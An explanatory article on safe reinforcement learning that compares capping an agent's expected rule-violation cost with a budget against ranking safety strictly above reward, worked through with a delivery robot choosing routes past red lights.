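# Ranking safety rules above reward or giving them a cost budget in reinforcement learning

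## How a safety rule becomes a cost signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot running one, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that a designer assigns for progress on a task, such as delivering a parcel. The reward alone doesn't stop the agent from doing harm, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning look for ways to add limits. Two of their approaches keep the safety rule separate from the reward. One caps how often the agent may break the rule, and the other ranks the rule above the task. Both need the rule expressed as a number the agent can learn from, and both use the same model of an agent.

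### The agent and its reward

That model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines it with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. For a delivery robot, the state might hold its position and the colour of the signal ahead, and the actions might be to drive on, wait or turn. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there.

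A policy assigns to each state an action or a mix of actions, for instance "wait nine times in ten, otherwise turn back". When the robot follows a policy π from the depot to a customer's door, it produces one run, or episode, and the rewards along the run add up to its return. Chance makes the return vary from run to run, so the usual yardstick is the expected return, an average over all the runs the policy could produce:

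$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 3.5. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run never ends, and it favors early reward.

A preference for earlier reward can favour a dangerous policy. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office and earns reward for each completed round. An electrical wire dangles across the path between two of the rooms. The robot can avoid the wire by retracing its steps, which lengthens every round, or it can try to fix the wire, with a 1/5 risk of damage that puts it out of service. If the repair works, every later round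 is short. Trying the repair has the higher expected discounted return because short rounds earn reward sooner. This reward function counts damage to the robot only as lost future reward, so a designer who wants to avoid the damage for its own sake needs a second signal.

### From a rule to a finite automaton

Traffic law is a good source of rules for a cost signal. The Florida Senate's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* requires delivery robots to obey all official traffic and pedestrian signals, and the D.C. Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device* sets a similar duty for the District of Columbia. The simplest form of this rule is "never cross on red". On the evening of 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn crossed on red. A city bus braked hard to avoid it, and up to nine passengers were injured, according to bb.lv's *Робот-курьер устроил ДТП в Таллине* (2026).

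*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) turns a rule into a number by chaining three functions. A translation function converts what has just happened into one symbol from a short list. That symbol determines the next state of a finite automaton, which is a machine with a handful of states and fixed transitions between them. A cost function then assigns a number to that state.

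The delivery robot's rule needs only two symbols. The symbol is *violation* when the robot is on a crossing whose pedestrian signal shows red, and *clear* otherwise. The rule automaton needs two states, Intact and Broken. It starts each episode in Intact, moves to Broken at the first *violation*, and stays there until the episode ends.

Rules about sequences need more states. Quint and colleagues forbid "dithering", which in one dimension means moving left, right, left, right or the mirror image, and their automaton tracks how much of the pattern the agent has completed. A move to the right is harmless at the start of an episode but breaks the rule after left, right, left. Designers can write the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and let software build the automaton instead of drawing it by hand. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*,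 Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) then identify the broken states automatically as those from which no path leads to an accepting state, meaning one that marks the task as done.

Deciding what counts as a violation is harder. Some traffic codes forbid proceeding at a red light but permit a right turn if it is safe. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, points out that a human driver can intuit what that exception means but an automated vehicle cannot, so someone has to specify that turning right counts as proceeding and that, for example, moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Neufeld doubts that temporal logic expresses legal exceptions naturally and warns that people make mistakes when they translate them. Neufeld instead proposes sending the current state and the relevant norms to a theorem prover for a logic of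 obligations, and punishing the agent whenever the prover derives that its action is forbidden. This punishment is also a number separate from the task reward, so the same training problem can use either method.

The translation function can also give the automaton the wrong symbol. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports an explanation of the Tallinn case from Pepe Aaviksoo, chief operating officer of Starship Technologies, the robot's developer. He said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system. If a robot mistakes red for green in training, its automaton receives no *violation* symbol, the cost stays at zero, and the agent learns nothing from the mistake. Aaviksoo added that the absence of approaching vehicles may have influenced the decision to cross. The rule has no exception for an empty road,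 but an agent that only weighs speed against the chance of a collision may well cross on red when no vehicles are coming.

### Why the agent must see the automaton

A rule automaton that runs beside the agent breaks the Markov assumption unless the agent can read it. Whether the next step on red moves the automaton to Broken depends on whether the automaton is there already, and neither the robot's position nor the colour of the light contains that fact. The remedy is to make the pair $(s,q)$ the agent's new state, where $s$ is the old state and $q$ the state of the automaton. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, write the transitions of this product essentially as follows:

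$$T'\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} T(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$L$ is the translation function and $\delta$ is the automaton's transition rule. The world moves with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton updates its state in step with it. The product is an ordinary MDP, so ordinary learning algorithms work on it.

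De Giacomo and colleagues describe a robot that must serve exactly one drink and one snack to every guest at a party and no alcohol to minors. The robot needs the automaton's state to act differently before and after a guest's first drink, but it does not need everything the automaton reads. A separate monitor can read the guests' ages and send the robot only the stage that the rule has reached. The paper calls this monitor a restraining bolt, after the device in Star Wars. The monitor also gives the robot extra reward for conforming, on a scale that somebody has to choose, whereas a cost signal leaves the task reward unchanged.

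Quint and colleagues tested the effect of letting agents see the automaton's state. They trained agents with and without it, under the same constrained method, in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The automaton tracked in ten steps how close the robot had come to a hazard. Agents that saw its state committed fewer violations in nine of the twelve tasks and earned more return in seven. But in one task where a simulated car presses buttons, violations rose from 0.009 of the unconstrained level without the state to 0.147 with it.

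### When expected cost is a probability

Let the cost $c_t$ be 1 at the step where the automaton moves from Intact to Broken, and 0 at every other step. Over a whole episode the total cost $C$ is then either 0 or 1, and its expectation has a simple meaning:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] = 1\cdot P_\pi(\text{violation}) + 0\cdot P_\pi(\text{no violation}) = P_\pi(\text{violation})$$

If 11 deliveries in 1,000 include a violation, the average cost is 0.011, which is also the chance that any one delivery includes a violation. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) derive the same equality in *Assured RL* by adding up the time steps. Their model ends the run at the first damage, so damage can occur at only one step. The probability that damage ever occurs is therefore the sum of its probabilities at each step, and each of those equals the expected damage at that step. The Broken state also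 limits damage to one occurrence, but it lets the robot finish its delivery.

The expected total cost equals the probability of breaking the rule if the agent incurs a cost of 1 at most once per episode and the cost is not discounted. Many published designs drop the first condition. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) scores every violation as −1, so its agent learns to minimise the expected number of violations. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) uses a cost that measures how often violations happen in an episode. This gives the learner a finer signal than a yes or no, and the cost is still zero exactly when the run never breaks the rule.

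Ranking policies by their expected number of violations per run can give the opposite order from ranking them by the probability of any violation. Suppose one policy breaks the rule five times in 1% of its runs and never in the rest, while another breaks it once in 2% of its runs. The second policy ranks better by expected count, at 0.02 against 0.05, but the first ranks better by probability, at 1% against 2%. The expected count is never smaller than the probability, because every run with a violation adds at least one to the count. A cap on the expected count therefore also caps the probability, but a cap on the probability does not cap the expected count. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about robots in general, noting that a limit on cumulative cost can also limit the chance of a collision, but that the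 two limits are not equivalent. Manganaris and colleagues hold that for hard safety rules what matters is whether a run becomes unsafe at least once, and they train their agent to classify actions on that basis.

Counting only the first violation also has a drawback. Once a robot has run one red light, the cost signal gives it no reason to stop at the next. A designer who cares about the second violation as much as the first should count every violation, but the expected cost is then no longer the probability of breaking the rule.

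Discounting distorts the cost in another way. Take two policies that each break the rule in 1% of runs, one at step 10 and the other at step 100. With $\gamma = 0.99$ their discounted costs are about 0.0090 and 0.0037, so the later violation looks less than half as bad, though it harms a bus passenger just as much. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) shows that the discounted cost is a weighted average of the probabilities of having failed within one step, two steps, three steps and so on, with weights that fall as the horizon grows. A single cost of 1 is finite without a discount, so it doesn't need discounting for the main mathematical reason reward does, which is to keep the sum finite. Reward and cost can also have different discount factors, as they do in the multi-objective MDPs of Skalse and colleagues.

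### Three routes for a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes to the same customer. Each delivery is one episode, and its cost is 1 if the robot is ever on a crossing while the pedestrian signal is red. The robot obeys signals as well as it can, but other road users can force a violation, for example when a van blocks the far kerb and the signal changes before the robot can leave the crossing. The longer routes avoid the busiest junctions but earn less reward because they take more time.

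| Route | Probability of a violation (expected cost) | Violations per 1,000 deliveries | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.010 | 10 | 4 |
| Middle | 0.011 | 11 | 9 |
| Short | 0.050 | 50 | 10 |

A policy may also mix routes. Cost and reward are both averages, so a robot that tosses a coin between Long and Short has an expected cost of 0.030 and an expected reward of 7.

No route or mix of routes gets below 0.010, so the robot cannot follow the rule if "never" is taken literally. Castellano and colleagues look for policies whose probability of a violation is exactly zero, and no such policy exists here. Quint and colleagues enforce their hard constraints by replacing a forbidden action with the next best until they find a permitted one. Their tests always had a permitted action available, but a robot trapped behind a van has none. The most the rule can require is that the robot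 break it no more often than it must.

Strict precedence makes that reading exact by requiring that no gain in reward, however large, justifies an avoidable increase in violations. In symbols, if $J_C(\pi) < J_C(\pi')$, then $\pi$ is the better policy whatever the two returns are. Skalse and colleagues cite Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as an example, where some laws are categorically more important than others. In the delivery case, the 10 violations per 1,000 on Long are unavoidable if the robot goes out at all, while Middle adds one avoidable violation per 1,000 and Short adds forty.

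If "safety comes first" means strict precedence, it requires choosing Long, which gives up more than half of Middle's reward to prevent one violation in a thousand deliveries. Engineers who use the phrase do not always mean that. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a self-driving car that must avoid collisions first, respect traffic rules next and only then consider fuel or comfort. They call their scheme a strict hierarchical priority, but they formally define it as choosing the policy with the most reward among those whose expected cost stays under a threshold.

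With a cost budget, the agent maximizes reward while keeping its expected cost at or below a fixed number $d$. If safety is ranked above reward, the agent first minimizes its expected cost, then maximizes reward among the policies that reach that minimum.

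## Cost budgets in constrained decision processes

Researchers call an MDP with a cost signal and a budget $d$ a constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. In symbols, the agent has to solve:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Both expectations average over an episode's possible starting states and everything that happens afterwards. A designer can add more costs, each with its own budget. In the delivery example, a budget of 0.02 permits violations in an average of 20 deliveries per 1,000.

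### The three routes under different budgets

The robot's choice among Long, Middle and Short is a small linear programme, a problem in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. Let $x_L$, $x_M$ and $x_S$ be the shares of deliveries on each route, none of them negative:

$$\max\; 4x_L+9x_M+10x_S\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.010\,x_L+0.011\,x_M+0.050\,x_S\le d,\quad x_L+x_M+x_S=1$$

With a budget of $d = 0.02$, the robot cannot take Short every time, because Short has an expected cost of 0.050. Long and Middle are both within budget, and Middle earns more, so it is the best single route, with a reward of 9. But Middle uses only 0.011 of the budget, and the robot can use the rest by sometimes taking Short. If it takes Short with probability $q$ and Middle otherwise, its expected cost is $0.011 + 0.039q$. That reaches 0.020 at $q = 3/13$, where the expected reward is $9 + 3/13$, or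 about 9.23.

| Budget $d$ | Best single route | Best policy if the robot may mix | Expected reward | Violations per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | none | none | – | – |
| 0.010 | Long | Long | 4 | 10 |
| 0.011 | Middle | Middle | 9 | 11 |
| 0.020 | Middle | Middle 10/13, Short 3/13 | 9.23 | 20 |
| 0.050 | Short | Short | 10 | 50 |

The same method works for an MDP with many states if the transition probabilities are known. In *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Tercan and Ozay (2025) write it with one variable $\rho(s,a)$ for each state-action pair, equal to the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these variables. Linear equations require the discounted visits to each state to match those produced by the starting distribution and the transitions.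 The resulting policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ budgets, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy, so with a single budget the agent needs to randomize between two actions in at most one state.

### λ as the price of safety

A learning agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it can't write down the linear programme. The standard way round this is the Lagrangian method, which folds the budget into a single score with a penalty weight $\lambda$ that is never negative:

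$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps. With $\lambda$ held fixed, the agent improves its policy for reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Then the training program estimates the new policy's cost and moves $\lambda$ by a step size $\eta$ times the overshoot:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

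So $\lambda$ rises while cost exceeds the budget and falls towards zero while cost is below it. The method is meant to find the policy whose lowest score over $\lambda \ge 0$ is highest, and Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why this is the best policy within the budget. A large enough $\lambda$ makes the score of any policy that breaks the budget as low as one likes, while the lowest score of a policy within the budget is its plain reward, at $\lambda = 0$. Under suitable conditions, the two optimisations give the same value in either order, which Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves for the corresponding pair of linear programmes.

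This example applies the method to the delivery robot, with $d = 0.02$, $\eta = 100$ and $\lambda$ starting at 0. For simplicity, the robot switches fully to the best-scoring route in each round.

At $\lambda = 0$ only reward counts, and the robot takes Short. Its cost is 0.030 over budget, so $\lambda$ rises by 3 each round and reaches 27 after nine rounds. Leaving out the term $\lambda d$, which is the same for every route, Short now scores $10 - 27 \times 0.050 = 8.65$ and Middle scores $9 - 27 \times 0.011 \approx 8.70$. The robot switches to Middle, whose cost is 0.009 under budget, so $\lambda$ drops by 0.9 each round. After two rounds it is at 25.2, and Short scores best again. The process then cycles, with the robot taking Short three times and Middle ten times in every 13 rounds.

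Those shares are exactly the best mixture in the table, because $\lambda$ can only return to its old value if the three rises of 3 cancel the ten falls of 0.9. But the robot never holds the mixture as its policy. It holds Middle in some rounds and Short in others. If a designer stops training in a Short round, the robot goes out with a policy that commits 50 violations per 1,000 deliveries, far over the budget.

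Fixing $\lambda$ at its ideal value does not help. At the crossover, $\lambda = 1/0.039$, or about 25.6, Middle, Short and every mixture of the two earn the same score, so maximizing the score does not lead the agent to choose the mixture that meets the budget. Szepesvári makes this point in general and traces the cycling to the relative speed of the two updates. Nearly all the papers he had seen that use two speeds adjust $\lambda$ slowly and the policy quickly. In his simulation with one state and two actions, that arrangement left the policy swinging between extremes, while the reverse settled slowly on the right mixture. He knew of no complete analysis of the reverse arrangement. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) is about methods in which the final policy converges, which removes the need to average over the training rounds.

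The number 25.6 is the extra reward available per unit of additional expected cost at this budget. If the budget rose by 0.001, which is one more violation per 1,000 deliveries, the robot could earn about 0.026 more reward per delivery. Tercan and Ozay give the general result that loosening a budget by $\delta$ can never add more than $\lambda\delta$ to the best attainable reward.

The price depends on the budget $d$. Between 0.010 and 0.011 it is 5,000, because allowing one more violation per 1,000 deliveries lets the robot switch entirely from Long to Middle. Above 0.050 it is zero. These prices follow from $d$ and the city's routes, so nobody chooses them. If the reward for Short rose from 10 to 100, the price at $d = 0.02$ would rise from about 26 to about 2,300, but the robot would still take Short in only 3 of 13 deliveries. In this respect a budget works as a rule should, since no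 reward, however large, raises the permitted violation rate above $d$.

### Avoidable violations inside the budget

A policy can still commit avoidable violations to earn more reward, as long as its cost stays within the budget $d$. At $d = 0.02$, the best policy commits 20 violations per 1,000 deliveries. The unavoidable minimum is 10, and the policy commits the other 10 only because they earn reward. Ranking safety strictly above reward would rule out those extra violations, however much reward they earned.

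Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the same thing with an agent that has to reach a target by a short path, where part of the direct route lies in an unsafe region. If the limit on time spent in that region is above zero, the best path cuts through a corner of it to arrive sooner, and if the limit is zero, the best path goes around it.

A budget can also leave the agent indifferent to violations that it could avoid without losing reward. Add a fourth route, Park, which earns 10 like Short but has an expected cost of 0.030. Anyone who cares about the rule at all would prefer Park, since it prevents 20 violations per 1,000 deliveries and earns the same reward. With $d = 0.05$, however, both routes are within the budget and earn the maximum reward, so both are optimal. Training does not break the tie either, because $\lambda$ stays at zero when neither route exceeds the budget, and the cost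 then has no influence on what the agent learns. A designer could add a tie-break in favor of the lower cost, but that is an extra objective and not part of the constrained MDP.

Tightening the budget to exactly 0.010 removes both problems, because it leaves only Long, which is also the policy that strict precedence selects. In general, a budget equal to the lowest attainable cost leaves only the policies that reach it, and the agent picks the one with the most reward. The example gives that lowest cost, but for a real robot it is hard to find because it depends on traffic, signal timing and the layout of the streets. Even a budget of 0.011 gives a different route. Skalse and colleagues consider the need to know in advance how safe an agent can be a weakness of budget methods in general. Szepesvári mentions a budget of exactly zero as a way to forbid certain states outright. No policy can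 be strictly inside that budget, but the usual guarantee for the Lagrangian method relies on such a policy, so Skalse and colleagues add a small tolerance to their own constraints.

### Budgets that no policy can meet

If $d = 0.005$, no policy is permitted and the problem has no solution, because every route and every mixture of routes has a cost of at least 0.010. The definition does not rank policies that exceed the budget, so Long, with 10 violations per 1,000, is as inadmissible as Short, with 50.

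With one budget, it is easy to check in advance whether any policy can meet it. Szepesvári points out that one can solve the ordinary MDP for the constrained signal alone and compare the result with the limit. For a safety cost, this means finding the policy with the fewest violations, which is also the level that strict precedence requires. With several budgets, the check is still a linear programme if the agent may choose actions at random. If it may not, perhaps because the operator doesn't want to have to justify a random choice after an accident, the check becomes NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

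The Lagrangian method produces a policy even when the problem has no solution. When $d = 0.005$, the cost always exceeds the budget, so $\lambda$ keeps rising. The robot takes Short until $\lambda$ passes 25.6, then Middle until $\lambda$ passes 5,000, then Long. Training therefore reaches the safest route only if $\lambda$ can pass 5,000. If the designer caps $\lambda$ at 1,000 to keep training stable, the robot stays on Middle. Once $\lambda$ is near 5,000, an error of 0.001 in a route's estimated cost shifts its score by about 5, which is the difference in reward between Long and Middle.

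A constrained MDP with several budgets does not rank them. Suppose the operator allows red-light violations in 0.010 of deliveries and collisions with pedestrians in 0.001, and suppose only Long meets the first limit, only Middle meets the second, and no mixture meets both. A person would probably accept running an extra red light to avoid hitting someone, but the constrained MDP has no place to record that preference. Tercan and Ozay measure how far a policy misses its constraints, but they keep a separate shortfall for each one, so if one policy misses only the first limit and another misses only the second, neither ranks above the other. In Lagrangian training both multipliers would grow, and which rule ended up with more influence would depend partly on the multipliers' step sizes, which engineers choose for stability and not to rank the rules.

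### The same state under different starts

A constrained MDP may have no policy that is best from every starting state. An ordinary MDP always has one, so an agent can choose an action in any state without considering how it got there or how likely it was to get there.

Szepesvári uses a two-state example to show that the best behaviour in a state can depend on how often episodes start there. The agent acts once, from either the left or the right state, and collects a reward and a second signal whose average must not fall below zero. If it starts on the right, it stays there and receives +1 on both. If it starts on the left, it can stay and receive zero on both, or move right and receive +1 reward but −1 on the second signal. When every episode starts on the left, the agent must never move. When 60% start there, it can move at most two times in three, because the +1 signals from episodes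 that start on the right offset the −1 signals from moving. When half or fewer start on the left, it can always move.

Under a cost budget, the best policy may always break a safety rule in a rarely visited state. Suppose the budget is 0.1, and roadworks divert the robot to a particular crossing in one delivery out of ten. The light there stays red for a long time, so the robot gets more reward by crossing at once. Suppose also that it can obey every signal elsewhere. If it always crosses on red at the diverted crossing, its expected cost is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, which is within the budget, so the best policy breaks the rule there every time. If deliveries began at that crossing, the same behaviour would have an expected cost of 1, and the robot could cross on red in at most one delivery out of ten. The danger to a bus coming through on green is the same in both cases.

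One can work out the limit that effectively applies at any such state. Let $p$ be the probability that an episode passes through it and $c$ the average cost of the episodes that don't. The episodes that do may then have an average cost of up to

$$d' = \frac{d-(1-p)\,c}{p}$$

At the diverted crossing this gives $(0.1 - 0)/0.1 = 1$, which is no limit at all.

The effect can also run the other way. The standard example comes from Haviv (1996), *On constrained Markov decision processes*, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through its numbers. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, averaged over all runs. In half the runs, whatever it does, it ends up in a part of the system where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. In the other half, it reaches a state $y$ and can choose between an action that leads to $10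 a step and one that leads to $20 a step with 10% of its time in bad states. The $20 action is within the limit on its own, but averaged with the other half of runs it gives 15%, so the agent has to take the $10 action. The formula puts the limit at $y$ at $(0.125 - 0.5 \times 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05$.

Haviv considered this a defect, since an agent at $y$ already knows that it has avoided the unlucky branch. Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal at $y$, but for a problem with a smaller budget, because the other branch has used up the rest. They suspect that this would not satisfy Haviv, and they concede that the adjusted budget may be unreasonably loose in states the agent seldom reaches.

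Which side is right seems to depend on what the limit is for. If an operator runs a thousand robots on the same policy and cares about the fleet's total, some of the robots actually end up in the unlucky branch, and it makes sense for the others to compensate. A traffic rule, however, applies to each robot at each red light, even if the robot rarely reaches that light. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference from ordinary MDPs to budgets violating two axioms of expected utility theory, Independence and Continuity.

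Engineers can limit the damage by solving the problem again whenever the starting distribution changes, for example when the operator moves the depot. Tercan and Ozay offer a check that takes less computation, using the solution for the old distribution to compute a ceiling on the reward attainable under the new one. If the old policy still comes close to that ceiling and stays within its budget, it can remain in service. Bohez and colleagues, in work that Szepesvári describes, impose the constraint from many starting states at once and train a neural network to predict a separate $\lambda$ for each. This is closer to what a traffic rule requires, because each starting state must then meet its own limit. For consumable resources, a cleaner fix is to include the remaining amount in the state, so that a robot with a half-empty battery is in a different state from one with a full battery. *Resource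 Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) notes that this restores the usual properties of an MDP but makes the state space grow exponentially with the number of resources.

### Averages and single runs

Another limitation of budgets is that a bound on expected cost applies to the average over runs and guarantees nothing about any single run. In Haviv's example, the permitted policy meets the 12.5% limit on average, yet half of all runs spend 20% of their time in bad states. Similarly, the robot's cost for each delivery is either 0 or 1, so an expected cost of 0.02 means that about 20 in 1,000 deliveries include a full violation and the rest have no cost.

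Haviv also considered constraints that apply to each run's own path. Under these, an optimal policy stays optimal in the states it reaches, but the constraints can easily be impossible to satisfy. In his example no policy can hold the unlucky runs under 12.5%, and in the delivery example no policy keeps every run free of violations. Other researchers limit the bad tail of the distribution, for instance the average cost of the worst 5% of runs, which Skalse and colleagues mention as conditional value-at-risk. This helps when costs vary in size, as with the severity of a collision. It adds little when the cost is only ever 0 or 1, because the tail average then follows directly from the violation rate. For example, if 2% of deliveries include a violation, the worst 5% have an average cost of 0.4.

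### Where a budget fits

The main argument for a budget is that other people can check whether it was met. Suppose an operator promises a city at most 20 violations per 1,000 deliveries. If the robots run exactly at that limit, 10,000 deliveries should produce about 200 violations, and if deliveries are independent, the count will typically vary by about 14 in either direction. A count of 250 would be strong evidence that the operator has broken the promise. An auditor needs only the promised limit and a reliable record of violations, which can't be the robot's own log if the robot sometimes mistakes red lights for green. A promise of "as few violations as possible" is much harder to audit, because the auditor first has to establish how few were possible on those streets.

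Budgets also suit costs that people are willing to trade off. Tercan and Ozay name energy consumption and time among the usual limits, and wear on a robot's wheels is similar. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) describe a transmitter that has to send data with as little delay as possible. Higher power makes each transmission more likely to succeed, so minimizing delay alone would call for full power all the time, and the designers therefore limit average and peak power. The features of a budget that cause trouble for a traffic rule do no harm here. A unit of energy saved in one state is as good as a unit saved in another, so the device can sensibly save energy in some states and use more in others. Using the whole allowance is also acceptable, so there is no reason to reward the transmitter for staying further below the limit.

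## Ranking safety above reward

A designer who wants strict precedence can skip the choice of a budget and give the agent a lexicographic objective. The word comes from the way a dictionary orders its entries: the first letter decides, and the second matters only between words that begin alike. Skalse and colleagues define the best policies under such an objective by narrowing a set of candidates step by step. With one safety rule above the task reward, the steps are:

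$$\Pi_0=\{\text{all policies}\}$$

$$\Pi_1=\Big\{\pi\in\Pi_0 : J_C(\pi)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi_0}J_C(\pi')\Big\}$$

$$\Pi_2=\Big\{\pi\in\Pi_1 : J_R(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_1}J_R(\pi')\Big\}$$

$\Pi_1$ is the set of policies with the lowest achievable expected cost. $\Pi_2$ is the set of policies in $\Pi_1$ that earn the most reward, and all of them count as optimal. A policy outside $\Pi_1$ therefore cannot be optimal, however much reward it earns.

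### The ranked choice of route

For the delivery robot, $\Pi_0$ contains Long, Middle, Short and every mixture of the three. Long has an expected cost of 0.010. Any mixture that includes Middle or Short has a higher expected cost, so $\Pi_1$ contains only Long and the second step has only one option. By taking Long instead of Middle, the robot gives up 5 units of reward per delivery to lower the probability of a violation by 0.001. It would still take Long even if Middle earned a reward of 9 million. Many people would find that too strict when the difference in risk is tiny, which is why designers often add a tolerance.

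Reward matters only between policies that tie on cost. Suppose a towpath offers another route, Canal, with a reward of 6 and the same expected cost as Long, 0.010. Then $\Pi_1$ contains Long, Canal and every mixture of the two, and $\Pi_2$ contains only Canal.

Ties are common within a delivery. Once the robot has crossed the last road before the customer's door, nothing it does can cause a violation, so every action has the same expected cost and the robot takes the fastest way to the door.

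In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) rank objectives and use the lower-ranked ones to choose among policies that tie on the higher-ranked ones. They credit the idea of ranked objectives to Mitten and Sobel, who had studied it in operations research in the 1960s and 1970s. In their example, a hungry ass stands midway between two plates of food. If it eats from one plate, somebody may steal the other, and if it stays in the middle to guard both, it starves. Eating comes first and preventing theft second. Without a limit on the first objective, the ass would always eat as much as it could, and the thefts would hardly ever affect its behaviour. Gábor and colleagues therefore set a threshold at the amount of food that keeps the ass alive and stop counting food beyond it. All policies that feed the ass enough now tie, and it picks the one that loses the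 fewest plates.

The researchers tested the approach on tic-tac-toe, ranking avoiding defeat first and finishing quickly second. The ranked program avoided defeat at 85% to 100% of the game endings it could reach, depending on its opponent, against 73% to 76% for a program that learned only from results. The researchers traced the gain to exploration, because counting moves to measure speed made untried moves look attractive. When they gave the results-only program an explicit exploration rule, it did about as well as the ranked one. The test confirms that the method can learn a ranked objective, but it isn't evidence that ranking makes a better player.

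### How it differs from a budget

A ranked agent looks for the lowest attainable cost itself, so an operator entering a new city doesn't have to guess how safe a robot can be on its streets. This also matters when conditions change. Suppose the city improves its signal timing and every route's violation probability falls by 0.006, to 0.004 for Long, 0.005 for Middle and 0.044 for Short. After retraining, a ranked robot still takes Long and commits 4 violations per 1,000 deliveries instead of 10. A robot with a budget of 0.010 would switch to Middle and take Short in about one delivery out of eight. It would earn 9.13 instead of 4 but still commit 10 violations per 1,000, so the better signals would make its deliveries faster but no safer.

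Ranking can select a policy even when none meets the budget. A budget of 0.005 rules out every route, but ranking still selects Long. If roadworks close Long, it selects Middle. Ranking only requires that some policy has the lowest cost, which is always true in a finite MDP (one with finitely many states and actions). With infinitely many options, there may be no such policy. Suppose the robot can wait at a kerb for any length of time, and each extra second lowers the chance of a violation towards 0.010 without ever reaching it. Then every policy has a safer alternative, so $\Pi_1$ is empty and no policy is optimal.

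Ranking safety above reward can select a useless policy. The ranking selects Long only because the robot has to deliver. If the robot may also stay at the depot, with no cost and no reward, then staying is the safest policy and the robot never leaves. A robot with a budget of 0.010 would take Middle ten times out of eleven, stay at the depot the other time, and earn 8.18 on average. A designer who wants a safety-first robot to make deliveries has to remove the option of staying, or rank the duty to deliver above some of the safety rules.

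The two formulations are equivalent when the budget equals $d^*$, the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach, as a budget of 0.010 did for the three routes. A ranking is therefore a constrained MDP whose budget is computed from the problem. One of the training methods of Skalse and colleagues uses this equivalence by first optimising the higher objective and then using the value it reached as a constraint. They still expect ranked and budgeted training to produce different policies in general, and a budget chosen in advance will rarely equal $d^*$.

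### One policy for every starting state

Under a budget, the best action at a crossing can depend on how often deliveries start there. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this can't happen under a ranking. In a finite MDP with ranked objectives, each discounted by a factor below 1, a single policy is optimal from every starting state. This policy is deterministic and stationary, so the agent never has to randomize and its choice depends only on the current state.

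The proof solves one ordinary MDP after another. For the delivery robot it goes as follows:

1. Ignore reward and solve the MDP for cost alone. For each state and action, compute the lowest expected future cost that the robot can still achieve after taking that action. By the standard theory, a policy minimizes cost from every state exactly when it always picks an action with the lowest such number.
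2. In each state, delete all the other actions. This leaves a smaller MDP in which every policy has the lowest possible cost.
3. Solve the smaller MDP for reward. This is again an ordinary MDP, so it has a deterministic stationary policy that is best from every state.

With more objectives, steps 2 and 3 repeat for each one. Gábor and colleagues had narrowed action sets in the same way in 1998 and proved that optimal stationary policies exist for a class of orderings that includes the lexicographic one.

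The proof works because the robot keeps or deletes an action by looking at one state at a time. At the roadworks crossing, a budget of 0.1 let the robot cross on red every time. In a ranked problem, crossing on red has a future cost of 1 and waiting has a future cost of 0, so step 2 deletes crossing on red, whether one delivery in ten passes that crossing or all of them do. A budget of exactly $d^*$ has the same effect at every crossing the robot can reach, since one avoidable violation anywhere would raise the average above $d^*$. A budget violates two axioms of expected utility, and a ranking violates only one of them, Continuity.

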